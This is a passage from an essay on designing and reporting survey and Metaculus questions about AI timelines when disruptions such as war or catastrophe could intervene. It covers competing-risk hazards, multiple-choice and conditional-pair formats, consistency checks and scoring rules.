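If both hazards are constant and independent, the analyst can also recover the undisturbed curve from a single question of this kind. Suppose respondents give 41% to AI within 20 years, 14% to a disruption first and 45% to neither. The combined hazard is −ln(0.45) / 20, or about 4% a year. AI comes first in 41 of the 55 percentage points where either event occurs, or about three-quarters, so the annual hazard is about 3% for AI and 1% for disruption. Without disruption, the chance of AI within 20 years would be 1 − e^(−0.03 × 20), or about 45%. With answers for several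 dates, the analyst can repeat this for each interval and let the hazards change over time.

The Metaculus question on reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict is similar, but it covers only the "neither" outcome. An analyst can learn little about AI from its 5% forecast without a separate forecast for conflict. Metaculus has one in *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, where about 3,300 forecasters put the probability at 22%.

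If "conflict" meant the same thing in both questions, the chance of no conflict by 2050 would be 78%. Subtracting the 5% chance of neither event leaves a 73% chance of AGI and no conflict. All, some or none of the 22% of futures with a conflict might include AGI, so the chance of AGI by 2050 could be anywhere from 73% to 95%. These forecasts also don't establish how often the conflict would come first. The forecasters disagreed more than the 5% figure indicates. Earlier, when the joint question had 89 forecasters, Metaculus showed a median of 5.0% but a mean of 16.2%.

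Asking about all the outcomes in one question is better than asking about each separately. Metaculus' *FAQ* recommends the multiple-choice format when exactly one option must occur, because it makes forecasters' probabilities add up to 100%, which its groups of separate questions don't. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked an AI system based on GPT-5.1 about mutually exclusive outcomes one at a time, and its probabilities often failed to add up.

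The disruption option is the hardest to write. Nobody can confirm by 2050 that a disruption has stopped AI forever, so the question needs an observable event, such as a five-year period in which no developer trains a larger model than the previous record. Some of those interruptions would end, and AI might still arrive before the deadline. A fourth option, "disruption first, then AI," would cover that case. Adding its probability to that of "AI first" gives the unconditional forecast with delays included.

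### Asking the same people both ways

A third approach keeps the conditional question and adds others. Each respondent gives the chance of AI by 2047 in the world as it is, the chance if no listed disruption happens by then, the chance if one does, and the probability of such a disruption. The four answers have to satisfy a simple rule:

chance of AI = (chance if no disruption × chance of no disruption) + (chance if disruption × chance of disruption)

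In the opening example of 100 futures, this is 50% × 80% + 25% × 20%, or 45%. The 25% is the share of the 20 futures with a catastrophe in which HLMI arrived first, which is five. If a survey left out the chance of HLMI given a disruption, an analyst could still check that the unconditional answer was between 40% and 60%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule as one of ten tests of AI forecasters. The test allows for some noise, and a forecaster fails only for errors at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. A survey of people would need a similar allowance.

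The closest human example is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey in which about one in ten AI experts remained inconsistent. The researchers also asked for the probability of each AI-progress scenario, so they could compare each person's unconditional forecast with the probability-weighted average of their scenario forecasts. But they flagged a mismatch only if the gap was more than five times the unconditional forecast. Someone who expected 2.5% growth could have given scenario answers that averaged 14% without being flagged.

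One reason for a lenient check is that people forecast median growth rates, and a weighted average of medians is not necessarily the overall median. Probabilities of AI by a fixed date don't have this problem, so a timeline survey could use a much stricter check. The survey would also be far shorter than the economic one, which took people eight hours on average.

When answers conflict, it is probably better to show respondents the conflict than to adjust their numbers for them. Karger and colleagues did this, telling experts to keep any flagged answers that reflected their real beliefs. Paleka and colleagues found that mechanically removing inconsistencies from AI forecasts didn't make them more accurate. Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to reconcile conflicting forecasts using the reasoning behind them, which reduced the error score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% without the reasoning.

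This design can't show whether people notice the clause in an ordinary survey, which would still take the split-sample experiment.

### What happens to the question if a disruption occurs

The designs also differ in whether anyone can score the forecasts after a disruption:

| Design | What the answers give directly | If a disruption stops AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption clause | The conditional forecast | Nobody can score it |
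| Whether, then when | The unconditional forecast | "Whether" resolves as no at the far date, and "when" is void |
| AI, disruption or neither | The unconditional forecast and the chance that disruption comes first | It resolves as "disruption", and everyone gets a score |
| Same people, both ways | Both forecasts and the probability of disruption | Only the answer that assumed no disruption is void |

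Metaculus collects conditional forecasts in a format called a conditional pair. Forecasters might give the chance of HLMI by 2047 if a major disruption happens by then, and the chance if none does. Once the condition is settled, Metaculus annuls the branch that didn't come true, so nobody is scored on it, and later scores the other as usual. A survey with a disruption clause includes only the no-disruption branch.

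The annulment rule can change what people should forecast. If HLMI arrives in 2035 and a catastrophe follows in 2040, a strict reading of "if no disruption happens by 2047" voids the forecast, even though HLMI arrived before the catastrophe. It seems fairer to annul the forecast only when the disruption comes first. But with the 41%, 14% and 45% from the earlier example, that rule would remove the 14 of every 100 futures in which disruption came first, and AI would arrive in 41 of the remaining 86. The correct forecast would rise from 45% to 48%, so the question has to state the rule from the start.

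A disruption clause is worse in a question with no deadline. "Will HLMI ever arrive, assuming no major disruption?" could resolve as yes or be voided, but it could never resolve as no. Metaculus warns that such questions reward people for giving probabilities that are too high, and says it should annul them even if the event happens.

The question about which comes first is the simplest to score. The logarithmic score is a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The forecaster who gave 41% to AI coming first, 14% to disruption coming first and 45% to neither would get a penalty of 0.89, 1.97 or 0.80, respectively. Someone who ignored disruption and gave 45%, 0% and 55% would do slightly better if AI came first or neither happened, but would get an infinite penalty if disruption came first.

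*A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (Guan, 2021) extends this score to forecasts of both which event comes first and when. If neither event has happened when scoring stops, the penalty depends on the probability the forecaster gave to neither happening by then. Guan proves that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs, as long as scoring stops at a time unrelated to the events. A war that destroyed the forecasting platform would break that condition. For a survey that asks only about fixed dates, *Survival Models* (2024) defines a similar score for the cumulative incidence at a chosen time.

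The two-part AGI question has a more practical weakness, because even an unconditional question needs someone to resolve it. Karger and colleagues describe the institute's panel as a three-year project, so somebody would have to reconvene it to hold a vote in 2050.

### Reporting the answers

Careful wording helps only if people who report the forecast repeat it. Grace and colleagues attach the condition to the 2047 date in their 2023 abstract. VentureBeat's article on the survey does the same at first, but later gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 without the condition, next to the 2116 date for FAOL, whose question had no disruption clause. Readers of that passage can't tell that only the 2047 date is conditional. Researchers drop the condition too. Karger and colleagues cite 2047 as the median estimate for AI outperforming humans at all tasks without mentioning undisrupted science.

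The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake in reporting its own result. A subheading in its Wave 8 post gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but the text below explains that this date applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Someone who read only the subheading would think the chance by 2050 was 50% instead of about 40%. The institute could have written "80% chance by 2100; if so, most likely around mid-century", which is almost as short.

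When a question asks how a panel will vote, the report should also describe the answer as a forecast of the vote. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes the institute for reporting an earlier result from the same panel as the probability of rapid AI progress. The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of 2030, so someone who was sure that 30% would choose it should have answered 30%, even if they thought rapid progress almost impossible. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute agreed to correct an error in its report.

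Anyone reporting a conditional forecast should put the condition in the headline, as in "50% chance of HLMI by 2047 if nothing major disrupts science." Below it, they should list the events that respondents had to ignore and say whether these included a treaty, a chip shortage or a voluntary slowdown. If the survey didn't specify this, they should say so and print the full question.

A report should show any corrected forecast beside the original curve and state the hazard it assumes. For the 2023 survey, it could say that the 50% chance by 2047 falls to 49% if events that permanently end AI research have a hazard of 0.2% a year, and to 45% if the hazard is 1% a year, assuming in both cases that these events are independent of AI progress. Readers can then redo the calculation with a different hazard.
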